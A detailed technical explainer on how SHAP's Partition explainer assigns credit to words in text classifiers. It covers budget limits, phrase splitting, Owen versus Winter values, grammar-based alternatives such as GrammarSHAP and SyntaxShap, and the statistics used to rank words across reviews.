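The other, more serious weakness is that the priority depends on the effect of the whole phrase, so a phrase whose words have strong effects that cancel out gets a low priority. For example, if "brilliant" raises the log-odds by 3 and "exhausting" lowers them by 3, the phrase "brilliant but exhausting" has a total effect of 0 and goes to the back of the queue. If the explainer never reaches it, all its words get a score of 0, even though two of them may have the strongest effects in the review.

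### Equal shares of an unopened phrase

When the budget runs out, the explainer passes the effect of each phrase still in the queue down the tree. It divides the effect at every branch in proportion to the number of tokens in each part, so all tokens in the phrase receive equal shares.

For "not good film", the budget decides the sign of "good":

| Calls allowed | Contexts in which the explainer opens "not good" | "not" | "good" | "film" |
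|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | neither | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | one | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | both | −3 | +1 | 0 |

With four calls, the explainer evaluates only the top split. It scores "not good" at −2 and divides that equally, giving each word −1. With six calls, it also scores the two words separately in one of the two contexts. That context contributes −1.5 to "not" and +0.5 to "good". In the other context, the phrase's score is still divided equally, which contributes −0.5 to each word. The final score for "good" is 0, the sum of the measured +0.5 and the −0.5 from equal division.

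The phrase's total is −2 in every row, so checking that the attributions add up to the model's output does not show whether the explainer separated the words. The total is easier to trust than the individual word scores because, once the explainer has split every larger group containing the phrase, splitting the phrase itself changes only how the total is divided among its words.

In one review from SHAP's *text plot* example, an unsplit phrase is 82 tokens long. The review is of *Bromwell High*, a cartoon comedy set in a school, and the phrase includes its praise for "the insightful students who can see right through their pathetic teachers' pomp". The phrase has a total of +1.306 in log-odds, by far the largest positive amount in the review. Dividing this equally gives each token about +0.016, so the tokens in "insightful" and "pathetic" get the same score.

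In the same review, the explainer scored "ran" on its own at −0.396, about 25 times the magnitude of the +0.016 assigned to "insightful". It compared texts with and without "ran", but it never hid "insightful" while leaving the rest of the block visible. The +0.016 is therefore no evidence of how the classifier responds to "insightful", and the two scores don't show that it responds more strongly to "ran". The classifier may well treat "insightful" as strong praise and "pathetic" as strong criticism.

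Another review on the page contains the sentence "Its not The Fisher King, but its not crap, either." The plot shows it as one block of 13 tokens with a score of +0.977, or about +0.075 per token. "Not" and "crap" therefore each get a positive score, though the combination of the two probably makes the sentence positive.

*Partition explainer*, an older page of SHAP's documentation, defends leaving credit on phrases. It argues that this "works well for text and image data", where it makes sense to credit a connected stretch of the input, but can be undesirable for tables. The defence holds for a coloured display, where the reader sees one block with one total, but not for a list of token scores, where equal division turns one measurement into 82 separate numbers.

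According to SHAP's documentation, the explainer's values equal the ordinary Shapley values for a linear model, which adds up a fixed weight for each word. This is true after a complete run, since each word has the same effect in every context. If the run ends before the explainer splits a phrase, the values can differ because the explainer divides the phrase's score equally among its words. For example, if "great" has a weight of +3, "but" 0 and "dull" −1, and the explainer never splits "great but dull", each word gets about +0.67.

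Users can raise the limit with the `max_evals` setting or look at the amounts before division, which SHAP stores with the explanation as `hierarchical_values`. They can also switch to the Permutation explainer, which can use the same tree and, according to the older documentation page, never leaves credit on phrases. It gives the same answer as the Partition explainer when calls are unlimited, but both give approximations when calls are limited. In that case, the Permutation explainer seems better for questions about individual words, because its estimates come from hiding those words.

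### One context instead of two

Setting `fixed_context` to 0 or 1 greatly reduces the number of model calls. By default, the explainer opens each phrase both with the neighbouring part hidden and with it visible. With `fixed_context=0` it opens the phrase only with the neighbouring part hidden, and with `fixed_context=1` only with it visible. Each phrase is then opened once, so a complete run takes 2(M−1) calls. For the 127-token review, that is 252 calls, well within the default limit. SHAP's code contains a disabled line that would have made `fixed_context=1` the default for text, with the comment "we err on the side of speed for text models".

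The drawback of this saving is that effects measured in a single context do not add up to the phrase's score. In "not good film" with `fixed_context=1`, the explainer measures "not" with "good" visible and gets −5, then measures "good" with "not" visible and gets −1. Deleting each word in turn gives the same values, and their total of −6 counts the interaction effect of −4 twice.

To correct this, the explainer leaves an adjustment on the phrase, equal to minus the interaction effect:

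$$-\big(v_{\text{both}} - v_{\text{left}} - v_{\text{right}} + v_{\text{neither}}\big) = -(-2+1-3+0) = +4$$

SHAP then divides the +4 equally between the two words, so "not" gets −5 + 2 = −3 and "good" gets −1 + 2 = +1. With `fixed_context=0`, the words would start at −1 and +3, and the amount left to divide would be the interaction effect itself, −4. Dividing it equally also gives −3 and +1.

This works because the phrase consists of two single tokens, and the Shapley value also divides an interaction between two players equally. It fails when the two parts of a split differ in size. If the tree joins "good" and "film" first and then adds "not", the interaction effect belongs to the top split, which has one token on the left and two on the right. The explainer divides the +4 equally among all three tokens, so each gets +1.33. The results are −3.67 for "not", +0.33 for "good" and +1.33 for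 "film".

"Film" never changes the classifier's output in any coalition, yet it has the highest score in the review, which violates the dummy axiom. In its default mode, the explainer still gives −3, +1 and 0 with this tree if it has enough calls to finish. So `fixed_context=1` avoids unopened phrases but can move credit to words that have no effect on the output. It is useful for a quick look at which passages matter but a poor basis for scoring individual words.

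The *text plot* example used `fixed_context=1`. In this mode, a complete run on the 200-token *Bromwell High* review takes 398 calls. The default budget in the 2024 code would have been enough to split the block of 82, so the published output probably comes from an older version of SHAP or a smaller budget.

### Owen values and Winter values

SHAP's documentation calls the Partition explainer's results Owen values, after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, who published the idea in 1977. Owen considered players who belong to groups, such as parties in an alliance. The Owen value is a player's marginal contribution, averaged only over orders in which the members of each group join consecutively. The groups can come in any order, and so can the members within each group.

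Fulop illustrates the difference from the Shapley value with a three-player game. The payoff is 1 if player 3 is present with player 1 or player 2, and 0 otherwise. A text equivalent is a classifier that reads "really very funny" and outputs 1 whenever "funny" is visible with at least one of the words before it.

In each order of joining, the word that first completes a pair of "funny" with "really" or "very" gets the whole payoff. "Funny" does this whenever it isn't first, which happens in four of the six orders. "Really" and "very" each do it in one of the other two. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for "funny" and 1/6 each for "really" and "very".

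Putting "really" and "very" in one group removes the two orders in which "funny" comes between them. "Funny" completed the pair in both, so it now gets the payoff in two of the four remaining orders:

| Grouping | "really" | "very" | "funny" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (Shapley) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| "really" with "very" | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| "very" with "funny" | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Fulop prefers 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 to the Shapley values, arguing that the two interchangeable players together fill one role, which is just as necessary as player 3's. This is persuasive when the tree puts the two substitutes together. In the last row of the table, the tree joins "very" to "funny" instead. The classifier treats "really" exactly like "very", but "really" gets nothing because it can matter only once "funny" has joined, and "very" always joins with "funny". Joining "very" to "funny" is a reasonable choice,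 since many readers would group the words that way.

The symmetry axiom of the Shapley value rules out unequal values for interchangeable players. Grouped values satisfy only a weaker form of the axiom, which guarantees equal values for interchangeable players or groups only if they belong to the same larger group.

Fulop's main objection to the documentation is that it calls the Partition explainer's scores Owen values. Owen's definition has only one layer of groups, whereas in SHAP's tree tokens form phrases and phrases form larger phrases, and the members of each phrase must join consecutively. Eyal Winter defined a value for such nested groups in 1989, and Fulop argues that the Partition explainer computes a special case of it, in which every group has exactly two parts.

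The two definitions can give the same result for texts of up to three tokens, as they do for "not good film", but they can differ for texts of four or more. If a text consists of a three-word group and one other word, Owen's rule allows 12 orders. If two of the three words also form a subgroup, only 8 orders remain.

Fulop is right about what the software computes, and some of SHAP's documentation now reflects this. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* explains that recursive Owen values are "also sometimes called Winter values" and labels the Partition explainer's results "Binary Winter values". SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) record that version 0.48.0, from June 2025, added Fulop's *Coalition explainer*, which accepts groups with more than two parts. The Partition explainer's reference page still used Owen's name a year later. Rashid and colleagues also use Owen's name, and they point out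 that his paper already sketched the nested case. The name matters mainly to someone checking SHAP's numbers, because the usual Owen formula for one layer of groups will not reproduce them on a longer text.

Fulop compared these values with ordinary Shapley values on a model that predicts house prices in California from eight features, and found them close for most of 100 districts. According to the SHAP demo, they are close because the explainer tests each feature both with all the others hidden and with all the others visible, and these two cases "bound the feature's attribution".

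A word's effect on an empty text and its effect when all the other words are visible do not always bound its Shapley value. For example, suppose a classifier lowers its output by 1 as soon as it sees any two of the words "slow", "dull" and "flat". Each word has no effect on an empty text or when the other two are already visible, so both bounds are 0. But each word's Shapley value is −1/3, because it is the second word added in a third of the possible orders. If the tree that groups the words joins "slow" and "dull" first, they get −1/2 each and "flat" gets 0. House-price data with eight columns is an easier test than a review, where words repeat and qualify each other.

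Besides being faster, hiding whole phrases leaves longer stretches of the text intact, so the classifier receives fewer inputs unlike those it was trained on. Fulop tested this idea on an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2020. The attack uses a model that classifies criminal defendants purely by race but gives innocuous predictions when it detects the artificial inputs that explanation methods create. KernelSHAP did not reveal the model's use of race. The Partition explainer did, though it also gave large values to some irrelevant features. The test used tabular data, not text, and Fulop warns that other attacks might still succeed, but the result supports the view that grouping makes the inputs more realistic.

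The benefit depends on the tree. Rashid and colleagues compared SHAP's usual tree for images, which cuts a picture into rectangles, with one that follows colours and shapes. They asked 20 people to rank explanations from four methods by helpfulness. Explanations from the shape-based tree came first in 51% of the rankings, and those from the rectangle-based tree in 6%.

### Blocks in the text plot

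The coloured text plot has its own rule for joining tokens, which it applies after the explainer has finished. The rule changes only the display, not how credit is divided. According to SHAP's documentation, it lets the plot show a group as one block when the effects of the group's parts are tiny compared with an interaction effect left on the group.

The plot divides the amount left on a phrase by the number of tokens in it, then finds the largest amount per token anywhere below that phrase in the tree. If that largest amount is less than 1% of the phrase's own amount per token, the plot merges the phrase into one block. Users can change the 1% default through `grouping_threshold`. An unopened phrase has nothing below it, so the plot always shows it as one block unless its own amount is 0. In the explainer's default mode, almost every block is an unopened phrase.

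Depending on `fixed_context`, the plot can also merge phrases that the explainer did split into words. Suppose a review contains "superb, superb", and the classifier's output rises by 4 when at least one copy is visible. Ignoring the comma, `fixed_context=1` gives each word 0, because the other copy is already visible, and leaves +4 on the phrase, so the plot shows a single block with +4. With `fixed_context=0`, each word gets +4 and the phrase gets −4, so the plot shows two words with +2 each. The stored attributions are +2 and +2 in both cases. The words in "not good" stay separate in either mode because their effects are far above the threshold.

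The plot and the explainer also pass credit down the tree differently. The explainer divides an amount in proportion to the number of tokens on each side. In a copy of SHAP's plotting code, the plot gives half to each side, however many tokens they contain. For "not good film" with `fixed_context=1` and "good film" as the phrase, the difference is easy to see:

| | "not" | "good" | "film" | Sum |
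|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored attributions | −3.67 | +0.33 | +1.33 | −2 |
| Numbers in the plot | −3 | 0 | +1 | −2 |

Both rows add up to the model's output, so the user gets no warning of the mismatch. The total shown when someone clicks on a block may therefore differ from the sum of the stored attributions for the same tokens. The +1.306 for the *Bromwell High* block also comes from the plot, so the stored values could be somewhat higher or lower than the +0.016 shares.

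## Grouping words by grammar

SHAP builds its default tree with very little grammar and without using the classifier. According to SHAP's documentation, the text masker computes the tree separately for each text. Every token starts as its own group, and the masker repeatedly joins the highest-scoring pair of neighbouring groups until only one group is left. Burton and Al Moubayed describe the score as favouring tokens that belong to the same word or have no punctuation between them (*SHAP Explanations for Multimodal Text-Tabular Models*, 2023).

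A set of debugging notes in Chinese, *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, lists every merge for the sentence "What a great movie! if you have no taste." in versions 0.39 and 0.40 of the library. In brackets, the tree is:

`(((what a) (great movie)) !) (((if you) ((have no) taste)) .)`

The masker joins each punctuation mark to the words before it only after those words have been grouped together, and then joins the two clauses. Within a clause, it mostly pairs words from left to right. It joins "have" to "no", whereas a grammarian would first join "no" to "taste". If the clause began with "you", the same pairing would give "you have" and "no taste".

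One extra word can therefore change the scores of the others. With four model calls, "good" got −1 in "not good film", half of the score for "not good". In "a not good film", left-to-right pairing gives "a not" and "good film" instead. If the classifier ignores "a", four calls give "good film" a score of +1, so "good" gets +0.5, although the word affects the classifier exactly as before.

A complete run is much less sensitive to the tree. In any tree, each of two words comes before the other in half of the permitted orders, so an interaction between just two words is split equally between them, however far apart they are. Only interactions among three or more words, as in "really very funny", depend on the grouping.

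A complete run needs more calls than the words alone would require, because DistilBERT's tokenizer adds a marker at each end of the text. The masker joins these two markers to the tree last. Hiding them doesn't change the text that the classifier receives, but the explainer still tests them, and then works through the sentence four times in identical contexts. The tree above needs 494 calls with the markers and 122 without them. Those older versions stopped at about 248, so "great" and "movie" each got +3.89 in log-odds, and all six tokens of the second clause, including the full stop, got −0.17.

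The default tree does worse on text that isn't prose. Burton and Al Moubayed explained classifiers that read a table row as one string, such as "Runtime (Minutes): 98 | Rating: 6.8". The tree grouped the runtime with the first part of the rating, so hiding that group left text that gave the film's runtime as 8 minutes. They wrote a masker that keeps table columns whole and replaces hidden values with values from other rows. For the same models, they ranked each input's features by importance with both maskers. The rankings had an average Kendall's τ of 0.46, on a scale where 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order. The grouping and the replacement values changed together, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the tree.

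Users can replace the default tree, since the Partition explainer accepts any binary tree or a function that builds one for each input (SHAP's documentation). A grammatical tree would therefore work with the existing software. The two methods below instead change how the scores are calculated.

### GrammarSHAP

A constituency parse divides a sentence into nested phrases. "The storytelling was amazing" splits into "the storytelling" and "was amazing", and each of these splits into words. *GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) takes these phrases from an automatic parser and explains the text once at every level, from single words to whole sentences.

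At each level, an adapted KernelSHAP treats every phrase as one feature, which it hides or shows as a unit. It runs the classifier on many such combinations and fits the usual regression. Computing word scores once and adding them up within each phrase is simpler, but can give a different result. In "really very funny", the payoff is 1 if "funny" and at least one of the other two words are present, and 0 otherwise. The ordinary Shapley values of "really" and "very" are therefore 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. If "really very" is one feature, it gets 1/2, because the payoff is then 1 only when both it and "funny" are present.

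The first version replaced hidden words with words from other texts, as KernelSHAP normally does. It was slow, it highlighted only phrases that agreed with the overall prediction, and it gave a large score to the end-of-text marker, which moved when the replacement text had a different length. Replacing hidden words with [MASK] instead made the method 60 times faster and removed the marker's score.

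Mosca and colleagues timed three methods on a laptop, using ten IMDB reviews and ten SST-2 texts:

| Method | Average time per explanation |
|---|---|
| Partition explainer | 2 seconds |
| GrammarSHAP | 183 seconds |
| KernelSHAP, word scores added up by phrase | 3,554 seconds |

The GrammarSHAP paper judged the quality of the explanations by looking at examples. In texts with both praise and criticism, GrammarSHAP picked out phrases of both kinds, while the Partition explainer left large blocks of text undivided and KernelSHAP showed only the side that matched the prediction.

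It isn't clear that grouping words by grammar produced the better explanations. GrammarSHAP's explanations were also one-sided before it switched to [MASK], so the choice of replacement token may explain the difference from KernelSHAP. The Partition explainer's large blocks are what one would expect from a run that stopped early, and GrammarSHAP took about 90 times as long. A fairer test would give both methods the same number of model calls. Mosca and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation was only qualitative, and they make a quantitative one their first priority for future work. They had not yet measured faithfulness, meaning whether the explanations reflected what the classifier responds to.

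### SyntaxShap

*SYNTAXSHAP* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses a dependency tree instead, to explain a language model's prediction of the next token in an unfinished sentence. The value of a coalition is the probability of that token when only the coalition's words are visible. A dependency tree links each word to the word it modifies or completes. The root, often the main verb, is level 1, the words attached to it are level 2, and so on.

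A permitted coalition contains all the words above some level, any selection of the words on that level, and nothing below it. The score of a word is its average effect on the permitted coalitions from its own level and the levels above:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{S}\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

Here S runs over those coalitions without word i, and N_i is the number of them. They all have equal weight, unlike in the Shapley formula. A weighted variant, SyntaxShap-W, divides each score by the word's level, on the assumption that words near the root matter more.

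For a 12-word sentence with 1, 3, 4 and 4 words on its four levels, the rule requires 204 marginal contributions, compared with 24,576 for exact Shapley values.

The film-review classifier can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose the parser makes "film" the root of "not good film", attaches "good" to "film" and attaches "not" to "good":

| Word | Level | Coalitions it joins | Effects | SyntaxShap | SyntaxShap-W |
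|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 1 | none visible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| good | 2 | none visible; film | +3, +3 | +3 | +1.5 |
| not | 3 | none visible; film; good and film | −1, −1, −5 | −2.33 | −0.78 |

"Good" never joins after "not", so it keeps its full +3, and the reversal lowers only the score of "not". This is closer to a linguist's account of negation than the Shapley value's equal split is. But the classifier scores the review at −2, while the scores add up to +0.67 and the weighted ones to +0.72.

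### Which axioms remain

SyntaxShap does not satisfy efficiency because of how it averages. If each word joined only after all the words above it, "not" would get −5 and the total would be −2. SyntaxShap also counts the effect of "not" on smaller coalitions, and nothing in the other words' scores offsets this. Amara and colleagues acknowledge the loss of efficiency but attribute it to the non-linearity of language models. That can't be the reason, because ordinary Shapley values add up for any value function.

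| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition explainer, complete run | yes | only within the same larger phrase | yes | yes |
| GrammarSHAP, one level, exact calculation | yes | yes, between phrases | yes | yes |
| SyntaxShap and SyntaxShap-W | no | only between words on the same level | yes | yes |

The row for GrammarSHAP follows from how the method is built, since each level is an ordinary Shapley game among phrases. Because the levels are separate games, the scores of the words in a phrase don't necessarily add up to the phrase's own score.

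Amara and colleagues argue that losing an axiom does not make the explanations worse, since the axioms can be a poor guide to selecting features. This is reasonable if one only wants to know which words to keep. The loss matters more to anyone who wants to read the scores as shares of a prediction, because SyntaxShap's scores cannot be read that way.

### How well SyntaxShap worked

The tests used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and the larger Mistral 7B. Amara and colleagues removed the last token from sentences in two collections, Generics (general statements) and ROCStories (everyday stories), and explained the token that the model predicted in its place. They then kept the half of the words with the highest scores and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They looked at the probability of the predicted token, the overlap between the ten likeliest tokens before and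 after, and the total loss of probability among the original ten. The last measure is shown below, and lower is better:

| Method | Mistral, Generics | Mistral, ROCStories | GPT-2, Generics | GPT-2, ROCStories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.687 | 0.657 | 0.578 | 0.576 |
| LIME | 0.686 | 0.663 | 0.579 | 0.587 |
| Partition | 0.687 | 0.661 | 0.550 | 0.542 |
| All coalitions | not computed | not computed | 0.518 | 0.517 |
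| SyntaxShap | 0.615 | 0.590 | 0.512 | 0.497 |
| SyntaxShap-W | 0.638 | 0.609 | 0.556 | 0.536 |

On Mistral, LIME and Partition did no better than random scores, while SyntaxShap reduced the loss by about a tenth. On GPT-2, SyntaxShap was only slightly ahead of the method that uses all coalitions, so its main advantage there is speed. The weighted variant did worse than the plain one in all four columns, which counts against the assumption that words near the root deserve more weight. No baseline kept the same levels but shuffled the words among them, so the gain could come from the shape of the coalitions rather than the grammar.

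Two further tests used a third dataset of sentences with and without negation. Across 72 sentence pairs, SyntaxShap's rankings for the two sentences were more alike when Mistral predicted the same next token for both ("A mom is a" and "A mom is not a" both led to "super") than when it predicted different ones. This difference was larger for SyntaxShap than for the other methods.

The other test covered 15 cases in which the model ignored a negation, as in "A father is not a father". Amara and colleagues reason that a good explanation should then give "not" little importance. For Mistral, SyntaxShap ranked the negation third or lower in 80% of the cases, LIME and the all-coalitions method in 60%, and Partition in 40%. Fifteen cases are very few, and a method that always gave "not" a low score would pass. The model may also have responded to "not" without changing its top prediction.

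SyntaxShap depends on the parser, which makes mistakes and is less accurate outside English. Amara and colleagues excluded sentences in which the tokenizer splits a word. A longer text needs a separate tree for each sentence, and these trees can miss connections between sentences.

### Related words that are far apart

In *A Hierarchical Explanation Generation Method Based on Feature Interaction Detection*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object to any tree that joins only neighbouring words. Their example comes from a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Both sentences mention a buffet, and the answer depends on connecting "available" in one with "has a" in the other. A tree of neighbours can group these words only by including everything between them. Transformers such as BERT can relate any two words directly, so their design doesn't require this restriction.

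The objection applies to both SHAP's default tree and GrammarSHAP, whose phrases are unbroken stretches of text. It matters most for group scores. A complete run of the Partition explainer still splits an interaction between two words fairly, however far apart they are, but it never gives a joint score for "has a" and "available".

Ju and colleagues use the model's behaviour to choose which groups to join. For each pair of groups, they measure how much each group's score changes when the other is removed, and add the two changes. They then join the pair with the largest total, wherever the two groups are. For "not good film", suppose a word's score is the effect of deleting it. "Not" scores −5 with "good" present and −1 without it, a change of 4. "Good" scores −1 with "not" present and +3 without it, also a change of 4. This pair's total is 8 and any pair with "film" totals 0, so "not" and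 "good" join first. They would still join first with "a" in front or ten words in between.

The experiment used BERT classifiers on SST-2 and MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. Ju and colleagues removed the top 10% or 20% of words, by deleting them or replacing them with padding, and measured the average fall in the predicted label's probability. A larger fall suggests that the explanation found words that matter more to the prediction. Their grouping raised the average fall from 52.5 to 63.6 points when they scored words by deletion, and from 62.5 to 68.5 when they used LIME. An earlier method that keeps groups unbroken reached 54.7.

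That earlier method differs in other ways too, so a more direct test changed only the rule for joining words. Allowing any words to join worked better than joining only neighbours on both datasets, which supports the objection. Joining only neighbours still worked better than having no groups, so adjacent words hold much of the useful structure. Ju and colleagues warn that the measure tends to favour explanations based on deleting words, and they did not test whether people find the scattered groups helpful.

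The advantage was less consistent in a later comparison. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, ran the LIME version of free joining against the same earlier method with unbroken groups, on film reviews and on TREC, a set of questions sorted by type. These are the average falls in probability, where higher is better:

| Dataset and way of removing words | Unbroken groups | Free joining with LIME |
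|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, deletion | 0.111 | 0.135 |
| Film reviews, padding | 0.139 | 0.135 |
| TREC, deletion | 0.074 | 0.068 |
| TREC, padding | 0.098 | 0.063 |

Free joining won clearly only once. The questions in TREC are short, which may leave fewer distant pairs to find.

Chen and colleagues also object to the amount of computation free joining needs, which grows with the cube of the text's length. Their own method learns two projections of the model's internal word representations, one that reflects the labels and one that reproduces distances in a dependency tree. It combines these with the effect of deleting each word, and builds groups of words that need not be adjacent. It scored higher than free joining and ran about six times faster than the LIME version. Chen and colleagues describe the deletion effect as an estimate of the Shapley value, but it measures only the effect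 of deleting each word from the full text, so it would give −5, −1 and 0 for "not good film".

In tests on TREC that removed one component at a time, removing the deletion effect hurt the results most. Removing the grammar hurt less, though slightly more than removing the label information. Grammar therefore seems to help, but less than measuring the model's response to each word. The comparison included neither GrammarSHAP nor SyntaxShap.

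## From many reviews to one ranking of words

SHAP produces one list of scores per review, whatever tree it uses. To rank words for a whole dataset, the library has to combine these lists into one score per word. SHAP's documentation does this for sets of ten and twenty film reviews and shows the results as bar charts.

### Matching words across reviews

When a user collapses a set of explanations, SHAP treats each distinct token as a feature. If the explainer left a phrase whole, SHAP divides the phrase's score equally among its tokens. It then gathers all the attributions for each distinct token, regardless of position or review, and applies one statistic to them, such as a sum. The result is one number for each distinct token in the reviews.

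The ranking depends heavily on which strings count as the same type. The text masker cuts tokens out of the original text, so they keep their capitals and any space that follows them. In the printed output in *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, for example, "What" and "great" have a trailing space, while "movie", before an exclamation mark, has none. The space doesn't seem to affect the matching, because SHAP's *text plot* example looks up "but" without a space, though one nearly always follows the word in a sentence.

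Capitalization probably affects the ranking by making "But" and "but" separate features, even for a DistilBERT that converts all text to lower case and cannot tell them apart. The four reviews in the *text plot* example contain two of each. One "But" scores +2.49 in "But still, this film is very lovable", and the other scores about −0.0005, its share of the score for an unsplit block of 157 tokens. The two lower-case occurrences score about +0.075 and −0.008, also as shares of larger blocks. The average is +1.24 for "But" and +0.03 for "but", compared with +0.64 for all four together. A user who looks up only "but" would miss the +2.49, which is the highest score in its review.

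Word pieces cause a similar problem. The tokenizer splits "lovable" into two pieces, which share a score of +2.385, and each piece becomes a separate feature unless someone joins them first. BERT's tokenizer normally marks pieces from inside a word with "##", but strings cut from the original text lack this mark. The "watch" in "unwatchable" would then be in the same list as the verb "watch".

### Five statistics

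Let O be the set of all occurrences of a type w in the dataset, n their number, and φ the attribution of one occurrence. The usual statistics are:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{signed sum} &= \sum_{o\in O_w}\phi_o\\[4pt]
\text{signed mean} &= \frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{o\in O_w}\phi_o\\[4pt]
\text{sum of absolute values} &= \sum_{o\in O_w}\lvert\phi_o\rvert\\[4pt]
\text{mean of absolute values} &= \frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{o\in O_w}\lvert\phi_o\rvert\\[4pt]
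\text{maximum} &= \max_{o\in O_w}\lvert\phi_o\rvert
\end{aligned}$$

In the library, these are `sum(0)`, `mean(0)`, `abs.sum(0)`, `abs.mean(0)` and `abs.max(0)`, where the zero means "across the texts".

The two reviews that SHAP's sentiment example explains in log-odds are enough to try them out. One is the science-fiction review. The other recommends an action film as a rental, and the classifier gives it a 0.982 probability of being positive. "But" occurs once in the first review, with a score of +0.76, and twice in the second. It scores −1.739 in "competently handled but there is nothing" and +0.096 in "clever but hardly profound". The signed mean is

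$$\frac{0.76-1.739+0.096}{3}=-0.294$$

and the mean of the absolute values is

$$\frac{0.76+1.739+0.096}{3}=0.865$$

The table gives all five statistics for "but" and four other types from the same reviews. The scores come from the text plot, so the stored attributions may differ slightly.

| Type | Occurrences | Signed sum | Signed mean | Sum of absolute values | Mean of absolute values | Maximum |
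|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| but | 3 | −0.883 | −0.294 | 2.595 | 0.865 | 1.739 |
| good | 2 | +1.784 | +0.892 | 1.784 | 0.892 | 1.422 |
| is | 7 | +1.130 | +0.161 | 1.448 | 0.207 | 0.455 |
| nothing | 1 | −1.313 | −1.313 | 1.313 | 1.313 | 1.313 |
| and | 5 | −0.066 | −0.013 | 1.277 | 0.255 | 0.544 |

Summing the absolute values ranks "but" first and puts "is" above "nothing". Averaging them ranks "nothing" first and "is" last.

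Of the five statistics, only the signed sums add up to a total that comes from the classifier's outputs. The attributions add up to 2.753 for the science-fiction review and 4.136 for the action-film review, so the signed sums of all the types in the two reviews add up to 6.889. The other four statistics have no such total, so a bar in their charts is not a share of anything the classifier produced.

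The charts in SHAP's documentation don't all use the same statistic. Given many explanations, the bar chart plots the mean of the absolute values by default (SHAP), as in the sentiment example's chart of twenty reviews. The *text plot* example plots the sum of the absolute values for its ten reviews, and then the maximum. The collapsed object records the operations applied to it, and the plots use this record to label their axes (SHAP), so the axis label shows which statistic a chart uses.

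The ranking also depends on the scale of the model's output. The sentiment example recommends log-odds, but its charts of twenty reviews use the earlier explainer, which works in probabilities. In the two reviews above, "nothing" has a higher mean absolute value than "good" in log-odds (1.313 to 0.892) but a lower one in probability (about 0.111 to 0.149).

### What the mean divides by

In a table where every row has a value in every column, the mean divides every feature's sum by the same number, so the sum and the mean give the same ranking. Words occur different numbers of times, so the two rankings can differ for text.

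For text, a word's mean score also depends on whether its total is divided by the number of times the word occurs, the number of reviews that contain it, or the number of all reviews. SHAP's reference page lists the mean without naming the divisor. The library almost certainly divides by occurrences, because it takes the mean of the gathered list of scores. The figures above use the same divisor. Dividing the totals for "but" by the two reviews would give −0.442 and 1.298 instead of −0.294 and 0.865.

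Users can check the divisor by dividing a word's `sum(0)` by its `mean(0)`. For "but" in these two reviews, it should be 3. The check is worth repeating after an update because the developers reworked the code for these operations in version 0.47.0, released in March 2025 (SHAP).

Dividing by occurrences can understate a word's effect when a review repeats the word. In the earlier "superb, superb" example, the two copies share an effect of 4, so each gets +2. If another review contains "superb" once, that copy gets the full +4. The mean over the three occurrences is 2.67, although "superb" contributed 4 in each review. Adding up the copies within each review, then averaging over the reviews that contain the word, gives 4. This seems better for a question about words in reviews, but the user has to write a few lines of code to do it.

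Dividing each word's sum by the total number of reviews, including those without the word, doesn't change the ranking, because the divisor is the same for every word. The resulting average is useful for comparing datasets of different sizes, because doubling the number of similar reviews roughly doubles every sum but barely changes the average.

### Frequency against strength

An invented set of scores makes the differences between the statistics easier to see. Suppose that "a" occurs 200 times with tiny effects in both directions, "superb" occurs twice with a strong positive effect, and "but" occurs 20 times with fairly strong effects in both directions:

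| Type | Scores | Signed sum | Signed mean | Sum of absolute values | Mean of absolute values | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 at +0.05, 100 at −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| superb | 2 at +1.5 | +3 | +1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| but | 12 at +0.8, 8 at −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 19.2 | 0.96 | 1.2 |

The sum of absolute values ranks the words in the order "but", "a", "superb". The mean of absolute values and the maximum both give "superb", "but", "a". Both signed statistics put "superb" first and leave the other two words tied at zero.

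A word's sum of absolute values is its mean absolute value multiplied by its number of occurrences, so a common word can rank high even if its average effect is small. With an average effect of 0.05, "a" needs 60 occurrences to match the total for "superb". In SHAP's *text plot* example, "a" ranks high in the chart of sums, partly because, according to the documentation, it is "very common".

The high rank of "a" makes sense if the ranking is meant to show how much of the change in the classifier's outputs the scores assign to each word across the dataset. The mean is a better measure of how strongly a word affects the output when it appears.

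The mean has the opposite weakness. It tends to fill the top of the ranking with rare words that happened to score high, because a word that occurs once keeps its full score, while a word that occurs a thousand times has its strong and weak occurrences averaged together. "Nothing" leads the table of real scores with only one occurrence. "Worth", the first word of the action-film review, would come just behind it with +1.247, also from one occurrence. SHAP's bar chart shows ten bars by default, so in a large dataset such words could fill it.

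Requiring a minimum number of occurrences helps, but a minimum of five would remove "superb" from the invented table, even though both of its occurrences suggest a strong effect. Printing the number of occurrences beside each bar would let readers judge for themselves.

The maximum depends on a single occurrence. If one "a" in the invented data had scored +1.6 and the other 199 had stayed the same, "a" would have ranked first. Common words also have more chances to produce an extreme score, and adding reviews can never lower a maximum. The maximum is useful for finding individual occurrences worth reading, but it is a poor measure of a word's usual contribution.

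### Direction and cancellation

A word with a negative signed mean pushes predictions toward negative on average, but not necessarily each time it appears. In the two real reviews, two of the three scores for "but" are positive and the median is +0.096, yet one large negative score brings the mean down to −0.294.

In the invented table, the positive and negative scores of "but" cancel out, so its signed mean is 0, like that of "a". A chart of signed means would put both words at the bottom, though a typical occurrence of "but" moves the output about nineteen times as far as a typical "a". In the real reviews, the five scores of "and" nearly cancel out, ranging from −0.544 to +0.385 and averaging −0.013.

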